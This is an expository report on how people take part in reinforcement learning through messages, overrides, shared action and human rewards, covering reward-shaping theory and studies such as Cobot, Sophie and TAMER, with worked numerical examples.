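# Four Ways People Interact with Reinforcement Learning Agents: Messages, Overrides, Shared Action and Human Rewards

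## Four places where a person can enter the learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring the highest totals. It can in principle do this alone, but people often take part by telling the agent what to do, taking over its controls, working next to it, or judging how well it is doing. Methods for involving people date back to the 1950s. The 2026 paper on SHARPIE, a platform for experiments with people and reinforcement learning agents, sorts these methods into four interaction paradigms, according to where the person enters the loop between the agent and its surroundings.

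### The loop of state, action and reward

The standard account of the loop is in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). At each time step, the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation, and selects an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a reward and a new state, and the next step begins.

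Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. For a robot, that includes even its own motors and the calculation of its reward, as well as any person nearby. One of their examples is an office robot that collects empty drink cans and can search for cans, recharge, or wait for someone to bring it one. The model represents the office workers only through the average number of cans the robot gets while it waits. An ordinary model can account for people in this way, but it does not describe what any of them does.

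A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the loop mathematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) writes it as a list of five items, $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a)$ gives the reward for that action. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

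Suppose a cart carries boxes through a warehouse to a packing station. At a junction it can turn left, turn right or wait. It delivers its box on the third step if it takes the right aisle, and on the fourth if it takes the left. Once in an aisle, it keeps driving. A delivery earns a reward of 10 and ends the trip, all other rewards are 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

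$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Turning right gives a return of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, and turning left gives $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, so the right aisle is slightly better.

A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the agent picks actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Say that partway through its training the cart turns left at the junction with probability 0.2, turns right with probability 0.7 and waits with probability 0.1. The value function $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. A second version, $Q(s, a)$, is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows its policy from then on. For the junction,

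$$V = 0.2 \times 7.29 + 0.7 \times 8.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times V$$

which gives a value of about 7.83. $V$ stands on both sides because a cart that waits is back at the junction one step later. Equations of this kind, which tie the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it, are called Bellman equations, and most learning methods rest on them.

The cart does not know any of these figures at the start. It has to estimate them from experience. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

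$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and the term in brackets is the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. With all estimates at zero and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the first delivery through the right aisle raises the estimate for the last step to 5 and leaves the rest at zero. The second trip raises the estimate for the step before it to 2.25. The estimate for turning right at the junction doesn't change until the third trip, when it rises to about 1. The agent learns slowly when rewards are late and rare, which is one reason to involve a person. People also keep agents out of danger, and they know what they want from the agent better than any reward function written in advance can specify it.

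### The division and its origin

The four paradigms come from *SHARPIE* (2026), an anonymous manuscript submitted to the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. The pre-proceedings in RLJ (2026), the conference's journal, do not include it. Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues (2025), from Utrecht University, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and TU Delft, presented an earlier version of the platform in *SHARPIE*. A ten-year Dutch programme on hybrid intelligence, the combination of human and machine abilities, funded the work. That version listed eight use cases rather than four paradigms, including reward annotation, teaching, action delegation and shared decision support.

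The purpose of the division was practical. The developers wanted to check that one piece of software could express a wide range of experiments, so they needed a map of the range, and they rebuilt one published study for each part of it. (In SHARPIE's *Frequently Asked Questions* they give a broader motive for the platform as a whole: AI that expands human intellect and does not replace it.) The paradigms in the 2026 manuscript are these:

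1. People and agents exchange messages. A message can be an instruction, a request for help, an explanation of the agent's internal state, or advice about an action, and it can take the form of text, images or something else.
2. People select the agent's actions or override them. The manuscript puts shared control here, and also learning from demonstrations, in which a person does the task and the agent learns from the example.
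3. People act as agents in the environment themselves, on a shared task or as members of a team.
4. People specify the reward or alter it. This covers evaluative feedback, a person's judgement of how good the agent's behaviour was, and reward shaping, the addition of extra rewards to guide learning.

The authors add that the paradigms do not exclude one another and that researchers often combine them.

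Messages and overrides can be hard to tell apart, since "turn left" and a push on the joystick may have the same effect. The difference is that the agent still chooses its action after a message, but not during an override. Najar and Chetouani similarly distinguish demonstration from advice by whether the teacher has to carry out the task.

### A notation for the four

*SHARPIE* describes the division in words and a diagram, without equations. This report adds the shorthand notation below to compare the paradigms, borrowing from several existing formal models.

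A message $m$ changes what the policy depends on:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\text{ becomes }\; \pi(a \mid s, m)$$

One could include the message in the state without changing the mathematics, but a separate symbol makes the person's input explicit. The agent still has to know what $m$ means. Najar and Chetouani describe methods that treat an instruction as a probability distribution over actions and learn that distribution from how the instruction is used. If a teacher makes a certain gesture mostly in places where the agent's own policy favours a left turn, the agent can infer that the gesture means left. The notation covers only messages from the person to the agent. When the agent explains itself or asks for help, nothing in the formula changes until the person answers.

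For overrides, let $g$ be a gate that is 1 when the person steps in and 0 otherwise, and let $a_H$ be the person's choice:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_H & \text{if } g = 1 \\ a & \text{if } g = 0 \end{cases}$$

This is a special case of the model in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021). The model adds to the MDP a function that gives the probability that each action is executed, given the state and the agent's policy. In an ordinary MDP, that function returns the policy. When someone interferes, the policy the agent holds (the virtual policy) can differ from the one its actions follow (the empirical policy). The model also covers a supervisor who blocks an action without choosing another. If an operator closes the right aisle to the cart, the probability of going right drops from 0.7 to zero and the other two scale up in proportion,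 left from 0.2 to two thirds and waiting from 0.1 to one third. A full demonstration is the case in which $g$ stays at 1 throughout.

A human agent adds a second action to the transition function:

$$T(s' \mid s, a) \;\text{ becomes }\; T(s' \mid s, a, a_H)$$

The form comes from Markov games, which extend the MDP to several players. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it for a person and a robot who share a reward function that only the person knows, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) uses the same game. In *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), which studies cooperation between people and AI, the two players also share a reward that depends on both of their actions. So the person's action can also be an argument of $R$, but in this paradigm the person does not decide how the agent's behaviour is scored.

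A human reward $R_H$ adds to the reward of the task or takes its place:

$$R \;\text{ becomes }\; R + R_H \;\text{ or }\; R_H$$

The sum is the form that Najar and Chetouani give for agents that already have a reward function of their own.

### The cart with four different people

Suppose four people interact with the cart, one at a time. A dispatcher radios "take the left aisle", and the cart's policy, given that message, turns left with probability 0.8 and turns right or waits with probability 0.1 each. An operator with a joystick overrides half of the cart's decisions at the junction and always steers left. A worker walks into the right aisle to fetch goods, so a cart in that aisle has to follow slowly and delivers two steps later. Every time the cart turns left, a supervisor presses a button that gives it a reward of +1. The table shows the figures for the junction before any further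 learning.

| Person | Probability that the policy picks left | Probability that the cart goes left | Return from turning left | Return from turning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.29 | 8.10 |
| Dispatcher (message) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.29 | 8.10 |
| Operator (override) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7.29 | 8.10 |
| Worker (human agent) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| Supervisor (human reward) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.29 | 8.10 |

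The dispatcher changes the policy's input but not $T$ or $R$. Judged by $R$ alone, the cart should not obey, because obeying lowers the value of the junction from 7.83 to about 7.30 while the message holds. The dispatcher may have a good reason, such as keeping the right aisle clear for a stock count, but $R$ rewards only deliveries. The cart must therefore obey for some other reason, such as a rule its designers wrote or earlier training in which following messages increased its reward.

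When the operator uses the joystick, the cart's policy stays the same and only the executed action changes. The cart cannot ignore the joystick the way it could have ignored the radio. Anyone who logged only the cart's movements would conclude that its policy picks the left aisle three times as often as it does. This matters for learning because the cart's experience now contains turns that its policy did not select.

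When the worker enters the right aisle, the left aisle becomes the better choice, even though the worker isn't giving the cart orders or grading its behavior. $T$ stays the same because the worker's action is one of its inputs, but the average result of a turn depends on how often the worker takes that action. If the worker enters the right aisle with probability $p$, turning right is worth $8.1(1-p) + 6.56p$ on average, which beats the left aisle only while $p$ is below about 0.53. A cart that learned its route on a quiet shift can therefore choose the wrong aisle on a busy one, even if nobody has changed its software or its reward.

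The supervisor also reverses the ranking, but by changing $R$, while $T$ stays fixed and the cart still executes every action it picks. Any button reward above 0.81, the difference between the two aisles, would have been enough. Sutton and Barto warn against such rewards. They argue that the reward should express what the designer wants and not how to get it, since an agent that earns points for capturing chess pieces may find ways to capture pieces and still lose the game. The supervisor's button rewards turning left, which is only a way to deliver the box. If it replaced the task's reward instead of adding to it, the cart would earn 1 for turning left and nothing for delivering the box.

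The cases also differ in timing. The dispatcher and the operator immediately change where the cart goes, while the worker and the supervisor change which aisle is worth taking. In those two cases, the cart keeps turning right until its estimates reflect the change.

In 1959, John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told, as Najar and Chetouani recount. The studies that *SHARPIE* uses as examples of the four ways of taking part came later, with human rewards in 2009, overrides in 2011, human agents in 2019 and messages in 2023. The history therefore starts with written advice and returns to messages once agents could work with plain language.

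## 1959 to 2003: programs that take advice, and the mathematics of added rewards

Early researchers in artificial intelligence expected people to teach machines largely by telling them things. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, argued that before a program can learn something, it must "be capable of being told it". He presented the paper at a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and most later authors date it to 1959.

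Machines could already learn from experience. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position, and it avoided repeating moves that had led to a loss. But no method then known could discover an abstract principle of play. McCarthy compared small changes to a program with mutations in a set of blueprints, most of which would produce a wart or parts that do not meet. A sentence can express a principle directly, so he proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve by making statements to it. They would need no more knowledge of its workings than they need to instruct another person.

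The Advice Taker would store statements in formal logic and draw conclusions from them. When a conclusion had the form of a command, the program would carry it out. In McCarthy's example, he is at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program is given the facts that his desk and car are at home, that his home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around a home and drive around a county. It also has a general rule that if a series of actions leads to a desired result, the program should take the first action. From 16 premises like these, it deduces that the first step is to walk to the car.

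McCarthy preferred to give the program facts rather than commands, such as an instruction to walk somewhere, because the program can combine a fact with others it already has, and the speaker does not have to keep track of the program's internal state. A machine can carry out commands faster, and it needs no previous knowledge to follow them.

The Advice Taker receives even its goal as a sentence, "want(at(I, airport))", while a reinforcement learner receives its goal separately, as reward. The SHARPIE division's distinction between messages and rewards therefore depends on a separate reward, which the Advice Taker did not have.

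The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said in the discussion at Teddington that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected, among other things, to the premise that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. If "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", the program could chain such steps until it concluded that everything was next to everything else, without noticing the error as a person would. McCarthy also could not fully explain how the program would pick out 16 relevant premises from everything it knew.

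He had not begun to program the system. In a progress report from MIT, McCarthy and Minsky describe a language for symbolic expressions in which they meant to write it. That language became LISP, and the first working advice-taking system, which Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues built around 1980, used LISP expressions for its advice. It played cards. Najar and Chetouani summarise the procedure that Hayes-Roth's group proposed in five steps:

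1. Ask for the advice or receive it.
2. Convert it into an internal representation.
3. Convert that into a form the program can use, a step called operationalisation.
4. Add the result to what the program already knows.
5. Judge whether the advice was any good.

The third step is often the hardest. In the card game hearts, players try not to win tricks that contain penalty points. The advice "avoid taking points" does not specify which card to play. The program has to work out that it can usually follow the advice by playing a card lower than the highest one on the table, and that this depends on which cards the other players still hold.

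### Advice for agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learners can readily carry out the fifth step, because the rewards that follow the advice show whether it was good. They need a person's help at the start, when rewards are rare and the agent's estimates are close to meaningless.

In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) had a teacher suggest actions while the agent learned. One part of the agent chose actions and another predicted how well things would go. Both parts kept eligibility traces, fading records of recent steps that determine how much credit each step gets for a later reward. When the agent stopped improving, the method cleared the traces and the teacher supplied actions to redirect its learning. The agent then reinforced those actions as if they had earned a reward. This sped up learning considerably because the agent spent more time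 in the useful parts of the task.

The teacher's signal fits three of the four paradigms. It is a message because the teacher names an action, and a human reward because it includes reinforcement. It is also an override if the agent always carries out the named action. The reward is the riskiest of the three because it can outlast the reason for the advice, as it could with the supervisor's button in the warehouse cart example.

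Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, had the person write rules instead. The person watches the agent and occasionally makes suggestions in a simple programming language. Kansas State University's *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (2000), a lecture on the method, gives sample rules for a simulated world. A typical rule is that the agent should move east if an enemy is near on the west side and an obstacle is near on the north side.

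The agent is a Q-learner with a neural network that takes a description of the state as input and outputs an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, for each action. Maclin and Shavlik's system, RATLE, translates each rule into new parts of that network. It uses a technique called KBANN, which adds a hidden unit that switches on only when all the rule's conditions hold. For a rule with two conditions, KBANN typically gives each condition a weight of 4 and the unit a threshold of 6. If both conditions hold, the unit's input is $4 + 4 - 6 = 2$, and its output, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.88. If only one holds, the input is $-2$ and the output is about 0.12. Another connection, from this unit to the output for "move east", raises the estimate for that action when the rule applies.

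From then on, Q-learning adjusts the rule's weights along with all the others in the network. If moving east in those situations brings less reward than the network predicted, the estimate falls and the rule loses its influence. If the rule is right about enemies but too broad about obstacles, training can change the weights on its conditions.

Maclin and Shavlik found that agents given good advice collected significantly more reward than agents given none. Advice helped at whatever stage of training it came, a result they had already reported in 1994 in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*. A second round of advice brought further gains, and the method did better than a naive way of using the same advice. The first finding applies only to good advice. An agent can unlearn a bad rule, but only by acting on it and losing reward through its mistakes.

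An adviser who writes such a rule names an action but doesn't give a number for its value. A later method let the adviser set limits on the agent's value estimates, for example "if this condition holds, $Q(s,a)$ is at least 1". Its successor dropped the numbers and accepted statements such as "if this condition holds, prefer action a to action b". Gregory Kuhlmann and colleagues trained a parser on annotated examples to translate a restricted form of English into if-then rules, so advisers no longer needed a programming language. Agents could follow unrestricted English only after language models were developed.

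### Shaping, and a bicycle that rode in circles

Najar and Chetouani class Clouse and Utgoff's method as reward shaping, because the advice changes the rewards, and Maclin and Shavlik's as value shaping, because the advice changes the estimates of value. The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for rewarding rough approximations of the desired behaviour and then gradually raising the standard. To teach a pigeon to hit a ball, the trainer might first reward it for looking at the ball, then for moving towards it, and finally only for hitting it.

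McCarthy had similarly thought that an intelligent system must have concepts of partial success, because clear successes and failures on difficult problems are too rare to learn from. In the early 1990s, researchers rewarded robots for partial success to help them learn to press keys and to forage in groups.

Unlike a pigeon, a machine does not get full or bored, so it will collect a badly placed reward indefinitely. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found this in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. The agent controlled the handlebars and the lean of the rider. Since it would almost never reach the goal by chance, they gave it small rewards for heading towards the goal, but no penalty for heading away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, earning rewards on the part of each lap when it faced the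 goal.

The agent had learned a good policy for the rewards it was given, so more training would not have stopped it from circling.

The same thing can happen in a world of three states. From A, the agent can only go to B. From B, it can go back to A or on to G, where it receives a reward of 4 and the task ends. The discount factor is 0.9. An agent that starts at A and finishes at once has a return of $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, and one that moves back and forth for ever has a return of 0. To encourage progress, a designer adds a bonus of 1 for every arrival at B. Finishing at once is now worth $1 + 3.6 = 4.6$. An agent that never finishes collects the bonus on every second step:

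$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

With the bonus, the agent does better by never finishing. The bonus would have done no harm if it had been below about 0.84, or if it had stayed at 1 and the final reward had been above about 4.74. But a designer can calculate these limits only after solving the task, by which point the bonus is no longer needed.

### The shaping theorem

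Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem in every task. The designer first assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state. The potential can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives, on top of the task's reward, the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

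The name comes from physics. A hiker gains potential energy climbing a hill and loses it on the way down, so a round trip adds none. Similarly, the agent gains reward when it enters a promising state and loses reward when it leaves.

The theorem states that a policy is optimal with these bonuses exactly when it is optimal without them. To prove it, take any path through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, and add up the discounted bonuses. Over three steps they come to

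$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)]$$

The terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ and $\Phi(s_2)$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. Over $n$ steps, the sum collapses like a telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the path goes on for ever, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero, and as long as the potentials are bounded only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That number depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did. Since this holds for every path, it also holds on average when the environment or the policy is random. The values of all policies from a given state therefore shift by the same amount:

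$$V_{\text{shaped}}(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The bonuses don't change the order of the policies or the gaps between them. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best with the bonuses also falls 0.1 short without them. This is useful because agents in practice rarely reach the exact optimum.

Now let $\Phi(B) = 1$ in the three-state world, and let the potential be 0 elsewhere. Arriving at B earns $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$. Leaving B in either direction costs 1. Finishing at once gives

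$$0.9 + 0.9 \times (4 - 1) = 3.6$$

and each lap gives $0.9 + 0.9 \times (-1) = 0$. The table compares the returns from A.

| Policy | Task reward only | Bonus of 1 at B | Potential of 1 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 3.60 | 4.60 | 3.60 |
| One lap, then finish | 2.92 | 4.73 | 2.92 |
| Never finish | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

The first and last columns match because A has a potential of 0. If the agent had started at B, every figure in the last column would be 1 lower than its unshaped counterpart.

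The proof needs one more condition when tasks end. If the agent stops in state $s_n$ after $n$ steps, the term $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$ does not vanish, and it depends on where and when the agent stopped. The designer must therefore give every terminal state a potential of 0. If the designer instead set $\Phi(G) = -5$, the last step would give a reward of $4 + 0.9 \times (-5) - 1 = -1.5$, finishing would be worth $-0.45$, and the agent would again do better never to finish. In a task with several exits, unequal potentials at the exits would act as extra rewards and could lead the agent to the wrong exit.

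Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus must derive from a potential to be safe when the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what the task rewards. For any other bonus, there is some task in which it makes the agent prefer a worse policy. In outline, such a bonus adds up to different totals on two equally long routes between the same two states. If the totals differ by 1, one can construct a task in which the route with the smaller bonus is better by 0.5 in the task's own rewards, and the bonus reverses the choice. The theorem concerns what a designer can guarantee in advance, so a bonus of another kind may still be harmless in a particular task, as the bonus at B would have been at 0.5.

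It also qualifies Sutton and Barto's warning against rewarding a chess program for captures. A program can safely earn points for capturing pieces if it loses points when it falls behind again and the potential returns to 0 at the end of the game. The points for captures then guide its early learning without making it prefer capturing a rook to winning the game.

The theorem does not specify which potential to choose. Klassen (2016) explains in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, why the best choice is the optimal value function. In the three-state world, this gives $\Phi(A) = 3.6$ and $\Phi(B) = 4$. The step from A to B then brings $0.9 \times 4 - 3.6 = 0$, the step from B to G brings $4 - 4 = 0$, and the step back to A brings $0.9 \times 3.6 - 4 = -0.76$. Each good action brings 0 and the bad one brings a loss, so the agent can tell them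 apart after a single step, without waiting for the final reward to affect its estimates for earlier states.

Nobody knows the optimal value function in advance, but a rough estimate can be enough. Ng and colleagues tested an agent that had to cross a grid, where it received a reward of -1 for each step and some of its moves went in the wrong direction. Their potential was the negative of the number of steps to the goal, estimated from the distance. The agent learned much faster with the bonus than without it, and still learned faster when they halved the potential. For tasks with several stages, they based the potential on the number of subgoals the agent had already reached.

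A poor potential can still waste a lot of training time. If a dead end has a high potential, the agent will keep going there until its estimates improve, even though the optimal policy has not changed. The evidence on whether potential-based rewards speed up learning is mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared bonuses for an improvement in $\Phi$ with bonuses based directly on the value of $\Phi$, using a simulated humanoid robot learning to walk. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but its results depended much less on the size of the bonuses, so it needed less tuning.

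### Bonuses as first guesses, and advice about actions

In 2003, Wiewiora gave a simpler account of these bonuses in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. The paper compares two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One starts with estimates of 0 and receives the bonuses. The other receives no bonuses, but its estimate for every action in state $s$ starts at $\Phi(s)$. Wiewiora proved that the two make identical corrections to their estimates throughout learning.

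The proof goes step by step. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the total change in an estimate since the start, and suppose that it has been the same for both learners so far. The learner with bonuses has the estimate $\Delta(s,a)$, and its next error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \Delta(s',a') - \Delta(s,a)$$

The learner with the head start has the estimate $\Phi(s) + \Delta(s,a)$, and its error is

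$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \left[\Phi(s') + \Delta(s',a')\right] - \Phi(s) - \Delta(s,a)$$

Since $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$, it can move outside the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. The next change and all later changes are therefore the same for both learners. On the first trip through the three-state world, with a learning rate of 0.5, both learners raise their estimates by 0.45 for the step from A to B and by 1.5 for finishing.

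The two learners' estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a given state. Any rule that picks actions by comparing their estimates, including the usual ones, therefore makes the two agents behave alike. In a simple task, a designer can skip the bonuses and write the guesses into the table of estimates.

This result connects the two styles of advice from the 1990s. Maclin and Shavlik put advice into the agent's estimates, where experience could correct it. A potential-based bonus gives advice through the reward, and experience can still correct it. A fixed bonus for obeying, like the supervisor's button, changes the task, and experience cannot correct that change.

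A potential over states can express "the left aisle is a good place to be" but not "turn left here". Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method to advice about actions in another paper of 2003, *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their potential $\Phi(s,a)$ depends on the action as well:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The sum still telescopes, but it leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action. The learned estimates are therefore too low for the actions that the adviser recommended. The agent corrects this by choosing the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$, which adds the potential back. Wiewiora and colleagues call this look-ahead advice.

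In the warehouse example, turning left at the junction was worth 7.29 and turning right 8.10. A dispatcher now recommends the left aisle, and a designer encodes this advice as a potential of 1 for turning left. The cart's estimates start at 0, so with the potential added, left scores 1 and right scores 0, and the cart tries the left aisle first. With enough experience of both aisles, its estimate for turning left approaches $7.29 - 1 = 6.29$. Adding the 1 back gives 7.29, which is less than 8.10, so the cart turns right. The advice affects what the cart tries first but not which turn it eventually prefers. By contrast, the supervisor's button, also worth 1, permanently raised the value of turning left to 8.29, which is more than 8.10.

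In a second version, look-back advice, the bonus compares the current action with the previous one:

$$F = \Phi(s_t,a_t) - \frac{1}{\gamma}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

After the sum, only a number set by the agent's previous step remains. This number is the same for every action now available, so the agent does not have to add anything back. The drawback is that the reward now depends on the agent's past as well as its present state.

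### Potentials that change during training

All these results assume a potential that stays the same throughout training. People, however, revise their advice as they watch an agent learn. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko dealt with this case in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). They let the potential depend on the time as well as the state:

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here $t$ is when the agent arrived in $s$, and $t'$ is when it arrives in $s'$. The sum telescopes as before, provided that the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one that was added when it arrived. The potential can change in any way between visits.

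Without this proviso, the agent can again do better by looping than by finishing. Suppose the potential of B is 1 whenever the agent arrives, and someone resets it to 0 before the agent leaves. If the program uses the new potential, the agent gains 0.9 on each arrival and loses nothing on departure. Finishing at once is then worth $0.9 + 3.6 = 4.5$, while going back and forth forever is worth $0.9/0.19 \approx 4.74$. To prevent this, the program has to store the old potential for one step.

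Devlin and Kudenko also showed that Wiewiora's equivalence fails when the potentials change, because starting estimates cannot include advice that someone has yet to give. When several agents learn at once, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko therefore proved a corresponding result for groups, that the bonuses do not change the Nash equilibria. These are the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

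*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose rewards or guidance adapt during training, including live feedback from people. A proof that the best policy stays the same does not show that a learner will find it while the rewards keep changing. Bahrpeyma lists as an open question how the speed of these changes relates to the stability of learning.

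## 2001 to 2017: people as the source of reward

Programmers wrote the bonuses of the 1990s before training began. Someone who cannot program can still watch an agent and send it a judgement by pressing a button. The earliest systems of this kind fed people's judgements to the learner as ordinary reward. This assumes that people, like a reward function, give the same number for the same action every time, score what the agent has just done, and never lose interest.

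### Cobot, an agent with 254 trainers

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, used rewards from people to train Cobot, an agent in LambdaMOO, an online chat community set in a mansion. Cobot was already popular for answering questions and keeping statistics on who talked to whom. In May 2000 they let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Any user could reward or punish it with a typed command. Cobot also counted gestures that users already made to one another, such as hugs and spankings, as weaker rewards or punishments.

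Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn separately from each user and then mix the policies of whoever was in the room. Otherwise a few keen trainers could have set its behaviour for everyone.

In five months, 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 of Cobot's actions. Most users soon stopped, and 218 gave 20 or fewer, too few for Cobot to learn a clear preference. User M, as the paper calls them, gave 594 and liked "roll calls", a word game in which people join in if they agree with a statement. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M with probability 0.99. User S gave only 69, but that was enough to raise the probability that Cobot would comment on the mood of the room from 0.11 to 0.38.

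Cobot's average reward nevertheless fell over the five months, even from Users M and S, whose tastes it had learned. Some users may have tired of the jokes. Satisfied users also saw no need to keep rewarding behaviour that was already right. Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward, the usual measure of performance in reinforcement learning, was the wrong one. Silence can also mislead a learner that treats it as a reward of 0, because an action that used to bring praise seems to lose its value as soon as the trainer is content with it.

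### What people meant by the reward

Cobot's users trained it as they pleased, whereas *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) studied teaching under controlled conditions. Sophie, a simulated robot, had to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. It used ordinary Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. The 18 participants could send Sophie a reward between -1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. They could aim the reward at a particular object by clicking on it, but the learning program ignored which object they chose. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie baked afterwards.

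All but one of the participants succeeded, but many used the rewards to point out what Sophie should do next, although the instructions described them as feedback. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object rewards were for the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, when Sophie had done nothing with it that deserved praise. Q-learning attributes such a reward to Sophie's previous action, which may have had nothing to do with the bowl or the tray.

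Participants also praised more than they punished, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing little right. Some said they expected the robot to learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suspected that people gave up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

Finally, people changed how they taught. Sophie's trainers gave more rewards as the session went on, at least through its first three quarters, whereas Cobot's trainers had given fewer over time. Participants could see Sophie's progress only when it restarted the task, and they gave more rewards once they noticed that their rewards were working. Many also stopped giving object rewards after correctly concluding that these had no special effect.

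In a companion paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a separate way to guide Sophie's next action. A second group of users, who had this option, taught Sophie significantly better on several measures. In terms of the four paradigms, the earlier participants had been using rewards to send messages because they had no other channel, so Thomaz and Breazeal added one.

### TAMER: learning to predict approval

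Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, kept the button but changed what the agent does with it. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), uses no task reward. The agent learns to predict how much the trainer will approve of each action, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. The loop runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the state $s$ and takes the action with the highest value of $\hat{H}(s,a)$, its current prediction of the trainer's approval.
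2. The trainer watches and may press a positive or a negative button, which gives a number $h$.
3. The program works out which recent actions the press was probably about, and divides the credit among them.
4. It compares $h$ with the prediction and corrects the model.
5. If nobody presses anything, the model stays as it is, since the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied.

Knox and Stone used a linear model in their experiments. It describes each state and action by a list of features $f(s,a)$, gives each feature a weight, and adds up the results, so that $\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$. After a press, the weights change by

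$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha \left[ h - \hat{H}(s,a) \right] f(s,a)$$

This looks like the Q-learning update without the term for the value of the next state. The task has become supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to labelled examples.

Step 3 matters when the agent acts faster than people can react. A common setting treats every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely. Suppose each action lasts 0.3 seconds and a press comes just as one ends. The action that just ended overlaps with the last 0.1 seconds of the 0.6-second window, so it gets a sixth of the credit. The action before it gets half, and the one before that gets a third. The program then uses the press as a label for all three, weighted by these shares.

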